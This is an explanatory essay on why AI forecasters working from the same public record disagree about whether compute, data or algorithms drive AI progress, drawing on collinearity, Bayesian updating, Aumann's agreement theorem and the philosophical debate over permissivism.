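# Why AI forecasters who share the same data still disagree, and when that is reasonable

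## The shared record of AI progress and why it fits several accounts

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when AI models, meaning trained systems such as those behind ChatGPT, will reach particular levels of ability. Forecasters work from much the same public history but publish very different expectations, in large part because they disagree about causes. They agree that AI models became far more capable after 2012, but not on how much of the gain came from computing power, better training material or better methods. Forecasters who credit computing power expect a tighter supply of chips to slow progress much more than those who credit methods do.

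Most of the debate concerns three possible causes of progress, or drivers: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model or run research experiments. Data are the text, images, code and practice problems a model learns from, and both their quality and their amount matter. Algorithms are the designs of models and the procedures for training them. A forecaster's account is their view of which drivers matter, how much each contributes and how they combine.

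### What every forecaster can look up

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI, measuring progress requires each model's release date, an estimate of its training compute and some measure of its capability. Forecasters of all views rely on Epoch AI for much of their evidence.

Dates are easy to establish, but capability is harder to measure because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a score) soon becomes too easy for new models, while older models could hardly answer any of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model of capability c scores σ(α(c − d)) on a benchmark of difficulty d, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability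 equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then found the values of c, d and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In one edition of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.0 and its GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026 scores 161.3, an increase of about 16 points a year. These scores are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Epoch AI fits the index to all results at once, so a model's score can change when results for other models are added. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

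Compute is the least complete part of the record. The same Epoch AI table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or most other recent closed models, and it labels the figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". The broad trend is clearer than the individual entries. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and by a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. Those rates equal 0.64 and 0.70 powers of ten a year.

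The shared record has no such column for algorithms and data. Analysts usually treat them together as software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. If a new technique lets a developer match last year's model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. No one observes the gain directly across the field, so analysts infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, and the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

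### Hundreds of models, few independent observations

Several hundred AI models provide less evidence about what drives progress than their number suggests, because many are so similar. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and had the details they needed for 231. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. Models from a single paper often use the same methods, so treating each one as independent evidence would have made the results look more precise than they were. Epoch AI's table has a more obvious form of repetition, with four rows for GPT-5.2, one for each reasoning effort setting, all with the same index score.

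Even models that are not duplicates are far from independent. A handful of companies build the frontier models, meaning those that set a new record on release, and these companies recruit from one another and read the same papers. Every frontier model on the index since 2023 comes from the United States, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...* that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, so the frontier since then consists of fewer than twenty spells in the lead. Ideas also spread quickly among these companies. In late 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in the data of Ho and colleagues every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Those models take up several rows in a dataset, but as evidence about the causes of progress they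 are closer to one event.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost when observations are correlated. If each of n observations has a correlation of ρ with every other, their average carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At an illustrative correlation of 0.2, 200 models carry about as much information as five independent ones. Using 2,000 models would add almost nothing, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ.

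### Two forecasters and one history

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points a year while compute roughly quadruples each year (0.6 orders of magnitude). Everything else that matters grows by one unit a year, where a unit is the amount of growth in a normal year. These numbers are invented, but the first two are close to the real trends.

Forecasters A and B both know this history perfectly. They also agree on the specification, which is the mathematical form in which a forecaster fits an account to data:

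yearly gain = a × (growth of compute) + b × (growth of everything else)

A credits 12 of the 15 points to compute and 3 to everything else. Dividing 12 by 0.6 gives a = 20 points for each power of ten of compute, and b = 3. B credits 3 points to compute and 12 to everything else, so for B, a = 5 and b = 12.

| Forecaster | Gain at the old pace | Gain if compute growth halves to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
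| A (a = 20, b = 3) | 12 + 3 = 15 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| B (a = 5, b = 12) | 3 + 12 = 15 | 1.5 + 12 = 13.5 |

Both equations reproduce every past year exactly, as does any other pair of values for which 0.6a + b = 15, such as a = 10 and b = 9. The forecasts differ only when the proportions change. After four years of halved compute growth, A expects the index to have gained 36 points and B expects 54. That 18-point difference is about the gap in Epoch AI's table between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129.3) and o3 (147.1), the reasoning model that OpenAI released five months later.

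The contrast between A and B is probably realistic. Ho and colleagues, who used a larger unit than the published index, put the yearly gain of frontier models at 0.55 units. They estimated that 0.1 to 0.5 units of this gain, or 18% to 91%, would have remained if training compute had stayed constant. A attributes 20% of the gain to everything other than compute and B attributes 80%, so both fit within that range.

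Some developers use far more compute than others at any one date, but comparing models released at about the same time does not settle the disagreement between A and B. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. On the speculative estimates in the table, Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute, or 0.88 of a power of ten more. It scored 147.1, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. With other things equal, A would have expected Grok 4 to lead by about 18 points and B by about 4. The result looks better for B, but A can reply that xAI had worse data or algorithms than OpenAI, or that the compute estimates are wrong, and no published data rule out either reply. An analyst can get an answer by assuming that software quality at any given date is the same in every laboratory, but a researcher at Epoch AI who had built that assumption into an earlier paper has since called it "clearly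 false".

The same problem arises within "everything else". Suppose it consists of data and algorithms, each growing by half a unit a year, and two more forecasters, C and D, accept B's 3 points for compute. C attributes 10 of the remaining 12 points to data and 2 to algorithms, while D does the reverse. Both get 15 points for every past year. If the growth of good training data halves while compute and algorithms grow as before, C expects 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 points and D expects 3 + 1 + 10 = 14. If compute growth halved instead, the result would distinguish A from B but not C from D, who both expect 13.5.

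Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method could not separate better data from algorithms that make better use of data. The Epoch AI researcher reports a related problem from trying, with co-authors, to divide software progress between more efficient use of data and more efficient use of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Their fit usually attributed more of the progress to data efficiency, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this result. The estimate of the combined effect changed much less, as one would expect when the record constrains a sum far better than its parts.

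### Noise, collinearity and the number of candidates

Three separate difficulties are at work in all this, and people who call for "more data" often run them together.

Noise is the scatter of observations around the trend. It arises because benchmarks contain faulty questions, release dates bunch together, and a laboratory may have a lucky year. More data reduces the effect of noise, but slowly, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. If a single year's gain typically differs from the trend by 4 points, the average over four years differs by about 2 points and the average over sixteen years by about 1.

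Drivers are collinear when they rise together, so that no one can tell their separate effects apart. More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. With another decade of data at the old proportions, A and B could measure 0.6a + b very accurately, but they would still disagree just as much about a. Statisticians would say that the data identify the sum but not a or b, meaning that no amount of such data could fix the value of either one.

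Failures of identification can be harmless. For example, the data don't determine the zero point of the capability scale, because adding the same number to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. That choice doesn't affect forecasts, but the choice between A's value of a and B's does.

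Real drivers are not perfectly correlated, so the data contain some information about their separate effects, though it can be very little. In an ordinary regression with two drivers, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.99 the multiplier is about 50, so an analyst needs about fifty times as many observations to get the same precision as with uncorrelated drivers.

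Statistical studies of language models have particular trouble separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute, because they use the publication date as their measure of algorithms. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues start from an established formula in which a model's prediction error falls as its size and training data grow. They then multiply both quantities by a factor that rises exponentially with the year of publication, and they interpret that factor as algorithmic progress. But compute has also grown by a nearly constant factor each year, so gains from scale can look like algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the growth of compute budgets at 4.1 times a year and argues that much of what earlier work credited to a steady flow of inventions may be a consequence of scaling. Ho and colleagues had already listed this overlap among their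 limitations, and Epoch AI's summary of their paper attributes the difficulty to the "historical co-occurrence" of algorithmic improvements and compute scaling.

Comparing models within a family can help, because one developer trains them on the same recipe at several sizes, so compute varies while data and algorithms stay the same. Ho and colleagues used such families in 2025 to estimate the effect of compute by itself. They found enough data for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The effect of compute was about 1.7 times as large in the family where it was strongest as in the family where it was weakest. Uncertainty in this estimate accounts for most of the width of their range from 0.1 to 0.5. The within-family comparison therefore avoids collinearity, but its estimate is noisy because it relies on twelve models from one company.

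The number of candidate drivers is a further difficulty, and it would remain even if each driver moved independently. A forecaster might divide compute, data and algorithms into ten drivers: compute for training, compute for experiments, compute at the time of use, the quantity of data, the quality of data, model design, training methods, later fine-tuning, the number of researchers and the help that AI models already give them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets of these that could matter, even before considering how strong each effect is or how the effects combine. If each new year of evidence ruled out half of the remaining subsets, which is far more than is realistic, it would still take ten years to get down to one.

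### What one slowdown year is worth

Forecasters seldom hold an account outright. They spread their confidence, and probability theory says how the spread should change. A prior is the set of probabilities that a forecaster holds before seeing the data in question, and a posterior is the set held after updating on them. The link between the two is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one account than under another. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

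posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In a year with the old proportions, A's and B's accounts both predict 15 points with the same scatter, so any result on the index is equally probable under either. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result doesn't change the odds between the two accounts. Someone who began with 80% on A's account will still have 80% on it after ten such years, and will have updated correctly.

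Now suppose compute growth halves for a year and the index rises by 13.5 points, which is what B's account implies and 4.5 points more than A's does. If yearly noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the likelihood ratio in favour of B is exp(4.5² / (2s²)). This is about 12.6 for s = 2, but only about 1.9 for s = 4.

The amount of noise strongly affects how far one slowdown year narrows the disagreement. Suppose A starts out 80% confident in A's own account and 20% in B's, and B starts with the reverse. With noise of 2 points, the slowdown year raises A's probability for B's account from 20% to 76% and B's from 80% to 98%, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 22. With noise of 4 points, those probabilities rise only to 32% and 88%, leaving a gap of 56 points. At that noise level, it would take four slowdown years, each coming out at 13.5, to shift the probabilities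 as much as one such year does with noise of 2 points.

The year also might not come out at 13.5. A result of 11.25, halfway between the two predictions, would have a likelihood ratio of 1, which favors neither account. Even if B's account is true, the result will land closer to A's prediction by chance about 13% of the time when the noise is 2 points and about 29% of the time when it is 4.

Such a year could well come soon. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which they could expand little faster than chip production allows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in frontier training compute slowed from 5-fold a year to that rate, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 powers of ten a year, which is not far from the halving in the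 example.

It may even have begun. The researcher at Epoch AI says that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data is the reason. If so, that supports B. It is hard to say how strongly, because the compute figures for most of these models are missing, and A can doubt that compute grew so little without disputing anything a developer has published.

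Informed people still take a very wide range of futures seriously. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030 and considers them all plausible. In the lowest, progress stalls soon after 2025, and AI models remain quick but unreliable helpers that need substantial human support. In the second, progress slows. In the third, it continues at its recent speed until AI models can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the highest, they match or surpass people across cognitive work and can learn new skills on the job. The scenarios rest on different assumptions about what drives progress. A stall could result from diminishing returns to larger training runs or from a shortage of compute or investment, while the highest scenario requires major algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in developing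 AI.

A and B can both read those scenarios, so each knows which kind of year would count against their own equation. Each has also seen the other's equation and agrees that it fits the past equally well. Should they converge now, moving their probabilities towards each other, or may each reasonably stay near 80% until a clean slowdown year comes?

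## The case that forecasters with the same data should converge

Work in economics, statistics and philosophy supports the answer that A and B should converge now. On this view, another competent forecaster's probability is evidence, and two people who treat it as evidence cannot knowingly keep disagreeing.

The best-known result behind the view comes from game theory. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, update by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for a claim, then those posteriors are equal. Having the same prior means that they assign identical probabilities before either has any evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities and trust each other satisfy this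 last condition. They don't have to reveal their evidence, which can be completely different.

Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, so both know of one head and one tail and both move to 1/2. That is the probability the two tosses together support, not a compromise. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on the economics site Econlib, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

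The same probability can sometimes come from different amounts of evidence. If each person privately makes four tosses, and one sees three heads while the other sees one, their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who hears "1/3" without knowing how many tosses the other person made can't tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and may reasonably give more weight to their own probability. The two can therefore still disagree after the first exchange. But their revised probabilities also contain new information, and Aumann's result implies that the exchange will continue until the probabilities are equal.

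### From exchanged probabilities to agreement

Forecasters can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as in this example from Aumann, with the labels changed. There are four equally likely states of the world, and compute is the main driver of AI progress only in states 1 and 4. Mira learns from her evidence whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Tom learns from his only whether the state is 4. The true state is 1, so Mira has narrowed it down to 1 or 2, and her probability that compute is the main driver is 1/2. Tom has narrowed it down to 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

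Each can work out the other's forecast, because Tom's would be 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2, and Mira's would be 1/2 in every state. They still disagree because Tom's forecast is not common knowledge. Tom can't rule out state 3, and in that state Mira could not tell whether his forecast was 1/3 or whether he had seen that the state was 4 and forecast 1.

The proof of the theorem relies on averages. We have to count all four states for Mira and Tom, because for each one, somebody might think that somebody considers it possible. Compute is the main driver in half of them, so if we average Tom's probability over the situations he could be in, weighting each by its likelihood, we must get 1/2: 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. If his probability were common knowledge, it would be the same in all those situations, so it would equal its average, 1/2. The same is true of Mira's probability, so the two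 would have to agree.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that conversation can supply the missing common knowledge. Mira says 1/2, which tells Tom nothing. Tom says 1/3, which rules out state 4. Mira says 1/2 again, and Tom can now rule out state 3, because in that state she would have become certain that compute was not the main driver. He moves to 1/2. The same reasoning works in general. If each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms, the announcements must stop ruling out possibilities after a finite number of rounds. At that point both probabilities are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

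A debate can make progress even when nobody appears to move, as when Mira changed Tom's mind by repeating herself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. Their later paper *Rational Dialogues* (2023) proved that any finite sequence of announced probabilities could open a rational exchange, provided that nobody contradicts a partner who has claimed complete certainty. So if A and B keep restating their positions in published forecasts, this does not prove that either is irrational. It is not evidence for the convergence view either. The theory is compatible with almost any short debate, so it gives little guidance on how a particular one should go.

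Forecasters can also agree on a number without sharing all their useful evidence. Suppose Mira and Tom each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the results match. Both say 1/2 whatever they saw, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although showing each other the coins would give them the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, who nearly always need only one step to reach the answer they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Human forecasters can seldom infer which observations led someone to say "70%", so they have more reason to share their evidence directly.

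### What the theorem implies when the data are already shared

Forecasters A and B have read the same databases and have no private information. If they had started from the same prior and updated correctly, they would have agreed before talking to each other. They know each other's probabilities and still disagree, so at least one of them updated incorrectly or they started from different priors.

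Aumann reported the view of another game theorist, John Harsanyi, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He did not think this objection was conclusive, because even people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic bias in handling evidence.

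In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Robin Hanson describes a practical sign that the conditions have failed, which he calls "foresee to disagree". Suppose A expects B's next forecast to be higher than A's current one, and tells B so. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, B will take the warning into account, and A can't go on expecting B's next forecast to be too high. Hanson observes that people often do foresee such disagreements, in experiments and in ordinary life. He adds that the result holds almost exactly under many slight relaxations of the standard assumptions about rationality, but not when priors differ greatly. The case for convergence therefore has to address priors.

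### Merging of opinions

One argument for convergence is that priors stop mattering once enough shared evidence has come in. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an early proof in 1954. The simplest setting has a few rival hypotheses and a long run of independent observations. Each observation adds its log likelihood ratio to the log odds between two hypotheses. As long as the hypotheses make different predictions, the amount added is on average positive for the true one. The total grows without limit, so everyone who gave the truth any probability above zero ends up close to certainty. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* quotes Savage and two colleagues, who in 1963 called this merging of opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

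David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem in 1962, which does not require a short list of hypotheses or independent observations. It applies to two forecasters who watch the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they care about. Their priors must be mutually absolutely continuous, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. Each forecaster then assigns probability 1 to the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about future evidence shrinking to zero.

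Mutual absolute continuity means that neither person rules out an event the other considers possible, as QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. They can still disagree by any amount about how probable the event is. Someone at 99% and someone at 1% meet the condition for that event, but someone at exactly zero and someone at one in a million do not, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as saying that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data. The condition is stricter than that phrase suggests, because it also covers claims about the whole infinite future. Nielsen and Stewart object that it assumes a great deal of agreement from the start.

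The theorem requires that the evidence eventually settle every question. A and B's forecasts already agree for years with the old proportions, so the theorem applies to their dispute only if the evidence also includes cases where their accounts differ, such as the slowdown year.

### How long merging takes

Even with informative evidence, merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch the same coin, which in fact lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by giving heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 tosses their probabilities for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. But there are still claims about the longer future, such as whether the long-run share of heads lies above a certain value, on which they differ by 23 points. This gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many. (Strictly,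 a different theorem guarantees merging for a coin of fixed bias, but the speed is what matters here.)

AI forecasters have no record of 600 independent observations. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to the claim that compute is the main driver and another gives 10%, so their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Five new observations that each favour the claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would multiply both forecasters' odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. With a ratio of 3, they would multiply the odds by 243.

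| Observations, all favouring the claim | Likelihood ratio 1.2 | Likelihood ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
| 5 | 96% and 22% | 99.95% and 96% |
| 20 | 99.7% and 81% | both above 99.99% |

With the weaker evidence, five observations reduce the gap only from 80 percentage points to 74, and after twenty it is still about 19. With the stronger evidence, five observations bring both forecasters above 96%. The first forecaster's odds remain 81 times the second's in every row, because each observation multiplies both by the same amount. The probabilities converge only because both approach 100%, where an 81-fold difference in odds is a small difference in probability.

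These figures are optimistic, since real evidence doesn't all point one way. If each observation can favour either side by a ratio of 1.2, about 55% of observations would support a true claim and 45% would count against it, for a net gain of one favourable observation in every eleven. The second forecaster needs a net gain of 29 to pass 95%, which would take around 320 observations on average. At a ratio of 3, the forecaster needs a net gain of only five, which would typically take about ten observations.

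The AI record is much closer to the short end of this range, because its hundreds of models amount to far fewer independent observations, and much of that evidence fits A's and B's accounts almost equally well. The limit theorems guarantee eventual agreement if their conditions hold, but they don't limit how much disagreement can remain after a record this short.

### Whether rational priors can differ at all

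If the data won't remove the difference between priors in time, a defender of convergence can argue that the priors should not have differed. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence supports exactly one rational degree of belief in a claim. If this is true and A and B have the same evidence, at most one of 80% and 20% is rational.

The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), partly by arguing that without it, belief would be arbitrary. Suppose the same evidence allowed a rational person either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it. Someone who wanted a true belief could study the evidence carefully or take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. White asks what advantage studying would have, given that both methods lead to a belief the evidence permits and neither seems more likely to lead to the truth. If it has none,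 then a person who accepts that the opposite belief would have been just as rational has lost the reason to trust their own. By the same argument, forecaster A can't say that B's 20% is as reasonable a reading of the record as A's 80% and also treat 80% as what the record shows.

Permissivists think one body of evidence can support more than one rational degree of belief, and *Impermissive Bayesianism* (Meacham 2013) argues that White's 2005 arguments against them fail. Uniqueness also has a practical weakness, because a forecaster can accept that there is one right prior without knowing what it is. An obvious candidate is to give equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours any of them. White has defended principles of this kind, and Meacham disputes that defence too. Under such a principle, compute starts with a 1/2 probability of being the main driver if the possibilities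 are "compute" and "everything else", but 1/3 if they are compute, data and algorithms. Two forecasters who both accept uniqueness could therefore still arrive at different numbers by dividing the drivers differently.

Hanson (2006) takes another approach in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, one that does not require anyone to know the correct prior. He starts from the fact that a prior has a cause. If someone learned that an experimenter had physically altered their brain to make them believe that fleas sing, they would see little reason to keep the belief. Hanson asks which causes of a prior a person can know about and still rationally keep that prior.

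To make this precise he introduces a pre-prior, which is the set of probabilities a person would hold before finding out which prior anyone was going to receive. It includes beliefs about how genes, culture or other processes hand out priors. He then imposes a consistency condition, which he calls pre-rationality. If qᵢ is person i's pre-prior, pᵢ is their actual prior and E is any event, then

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

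In words, when people start from their pre-prior and learn which priors everyone received, they should arrive at the prior they actually have.

Suppose a coin toss had decided which of A and B would start at 80% on compute and which at 20%. Under the condition, A's pre-prior probability for compute would have to become 80% after one result and 20% after the other. But the toss has nothing to do with what drives AI, so learning its result should leave the probability unchanged. A therefore can't satisfy the condition with different priors in the two cases, and neither can B. Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can keep their different priors only if each believes that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe really was more likely. Each must also believe that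 the other's prior tracks the truth only so far as it varies with his own. Ordinary genetic inheritance doesn't support such beliefs, because it works the same way for both astronomers and doesn't depend on facts about cosmology.

Hanson's argument allows forecasters A and B to have different priors, but it requires each to have grounds for thinking that whatever produced their own prior was better at tracking the causes of AI progress than whatever produced the other's. It is hard to see what those grounds could be if A, raised in B's place, would have had B's prior.

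The weakest part of the argument is probably the pre-prior, which nobody has ever held. A critic can say that people must judge the origins of their beliefs using the beliefs they have, including the prior in question. Hanson answers a related worry, that people learn about genetics and culture only long after acquiring their priors, by showing that the results still hold when everyone takes such background information as given. That does not oblige anyone to accept the pre-rationality condition, but it makes it harder for A to end the discussion by saying "that is just my prior."

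### Sharing reasons as well as data

A might defend the 80% by pointing to relevant experience, such as ten years of building AI models. In Hanson's framework, this doesn't justify a different prior, because what people learn from experience counts as information, not part of their prior. But A can share that information, which is a quicker way to reach agreement.

Suppose A and B both began at even odds. A spent ten years on speech recognition, where larger training runs kept beating clever designs, and drew from this a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of compute. B spent them on problems where new methods produced most of the gains, and drew a ratio of 4 to 1 against. These experiences brought them to 80% and 20% before either opened Epoch AI's database, and each now calls the result a prior. If they describe their experiences and accept each other's accounts, the two ratios cancel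 and both return to 50% without any new data about AI.

The forecast they should converge on depends on the evidence each has, so it may not be the midpoint. If B had simply picked up the habit of saying 20% from colleagues, without evidence, only A's ratio would count and both should move to 80%. They also have to check whether their evidence overlaps. If A and a third forecaster, also at 80%, both learned the same lesson from one famous project, counting it twice would give odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence supports 4 to 1.

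Sharing reasons can also correct failures of reasoning. Aumann's theorem assumes that people see every implication of what they know, but real forecasters miss some. A and B may both have read the paper behind a popular estimate of algorithmic progress, but only B noticed that the estimate depends on treating all laboratories as equally good. A, who has used the estimate, doesn't draw the same evidence from the paper until B explains this.

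This is the best reply to the arithmetic on the speed of convergence, which assumed that only new observations could move forecasters from their starting points of 90% and 10%. If most of an actual forecaster's starting point summarizes older evidence, discussing that evidence could do in one conversation what might otherwise take decades of observations at 1.2 to 1.

The strength of this reply depends on how fully forecasters can explain their judgements, and some of A's experience will be hard to put into words. B also has to decide how relevant speech recognition in one decade is to general-purpose models in the next, and people can disagree about that just as they disagree about compute. A defender of convergence will ask for the reasons behind that judgement too, and then for the reasons behind those. If A and B still disagree when they have nothing left to tell each other, the defender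 must hold that at least one of them is mistaken, even if neither can find the mistake.

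## The case that lasting disagreement can be reasonable

Permissivists hold that A and B can pool everything they know, reason correctly and still assign different probabilities without either being mistaken. In *Online Papers*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes one of his essays as an argument against the uniqueness thesis.

Something besides the evidence must then help determine what a person believes. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, calls it the person's epistemic standards. These amount to a rule for turning any body of evidence into a degree of belief, which the person trusts to produce high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. A Bayesian's standards are the prior and the conditional probabilities that go with it.

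### What the evidence leaves open

Forecasters need standards, for example, to decide how much fit to give up for simplicity. Suppose two analysts have 40 independent observations of AI progress and are choosing between two equations. One has a single steady trend, while the other lets the trend change speed at a certain date and fits better because it has an extra number to adjust. Statisticians often measure the improvement by the rise in twice the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the data under the fitted equation). If the rise is 3, an analyst who uses the Akaike information criterion accepts the change of speed, because that criterion requires a rise of more than 2 for each extra number. An analyst who uses the Bayesian information criterion keeps the steady trend, because the rise would have to exceed the natural logarithm of the number of observations, here about 3.7.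 Akaike's criterion suits people who want to predict new data and the Bayesian criterion suits people who want to find the most probable equation, but the analysts can't use the 40 observations to determine which aim they should have.

Schoenfield also doubts that reason could be as precise as uniqueness requires. If uniqueness is true, there is some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that a person must see before it is rational to believe all ravens are black. She finds it implausible that a general capacity for reasoning would let anyone recognise that number. This is a good argument for some leeway, but it supports small differences better than large ones. Someone who accepts that we can't use reason to choose between 60% and 62% may still think we can use it to choose between 20% and 80%.

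Permissivists often point to science for examples. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs and about the plates and spikes of Stegosaurus, which may have regulated its temperature, protected it or helped the animals recognise one another. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, note that philosophers of science consider such cases uncontroversial, since the evidence available at a given time often fails to single out one theory. But these cases give less support to reasonable disagreement about probabilities than about theories. A believer in uniqueness can agree that the fossils don't single out a theory, and conclude that everyone should therefore divide their confidence among the theories in the same way.

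Experts may also have less evidence in common than it seems. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that jurors who hear the same testimony bring different lifetimes of experience to it. Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers, which palaeontologists can easily share. She argues that if incidental experience counted too, we could rarely say who was better placed to judge a question. Her answer is less convincing for AI forecasting, where experience like A's ten years in speech recognition is clearly relevant and much of it is never published.

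Permissivists can appeal to standards to answer White's example of a pill that produces one of two permitted beliefs at random. People who trust their own standards think they are more likely to reach the truth by applying them than by taking the pill, so they still have a reason to study the evidence. Jackson and LaFore make the more general point that the evidence may permit two attitudes even though the evidence and a person's standards together permit only one. Schoenfield goes further, concluding that if the evidence really does permit both beliefs, people who learn that their upbringing gave them one of the two need not lose much confidence in it. This conflicts with Hanson's argument about the origins of priors. A defender of convergence will reply that any set of standards looks reliable when judged by itself, so A's trust in A's standards is no better evidence than B's trust in B's.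 The dispute is over whether people may use their own standards to judge those standards, or first need neutral grounds for trusting them.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, a forthcoming paper, raises a different difficulty. Permissivists have collected examples, but the paper argues that they can't explain why a particular body of evidence permits several attitudes, or how wide a range it permits. Economists and computer scientists have done some of this explanatory work, mostly without taking sides on permissivism, by describing a situation exactly and then calculating whether people who share evidence in it will end up agreeing.

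### Doubts about what the evidence means

The simplest convergence theorems assume that people know how the evidence relates to the truth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) relaxes this assumption slightly. In its main example, the truth is one of two states, and two people with different priors watch the same endless series of signals, which come in two kinds. If both people knew how often each kind occurs in each state, the long-run share of each kind would reveal the truth. In the example, however, they are only almost sure of these frequencies.

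They illustrate such doubt with a university president who has to approve a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The department head tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. The candidate's three papers in it impress her, and two more would impress her further. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt the department head's description of the journal.

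Suppose Mira and Tom want to know whether compute is the main driver of AI progress. Mira is 99% sure that if it is, between 69% and 71% of observations will point to compute. Tom is 99% sure that the share will be between 74% and 76%. If compute is not the main driver, both are 99% sure that the share will be between 24% and 26%. In each case, they spread the remaining 1% evenly over all possible shares. After an extremely long record, the share turns out to be 70%. For Mira, this result is about 5,000 times as probable if compute is the main driver as it is otherwise, so she becomes practically certain that it is. For Tom, the result lies outside both ranges and is equally probable either way, so his likelihood ratio is 1. If he started out 30% confident that compute is the main driver, he stays at 30% forever.

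Both have followed the rules of probability exactly. They also agree that about 70% of future observations will point to compute, so their opinions have merged in the sense that Blackwell and Dubins proved. They still disagree about the cause behind the observations. Making them surer of their assumptions wouldn't end the disagreement, because if they left only one chance in a million for other shares, instead of one in a hundred, Tom's ratio would still be 1. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in every version of the standard model, some vanishingly small doubt about the signals is enough to leave a substantial disagreement in the limit, even when both people expect the same frequencies.

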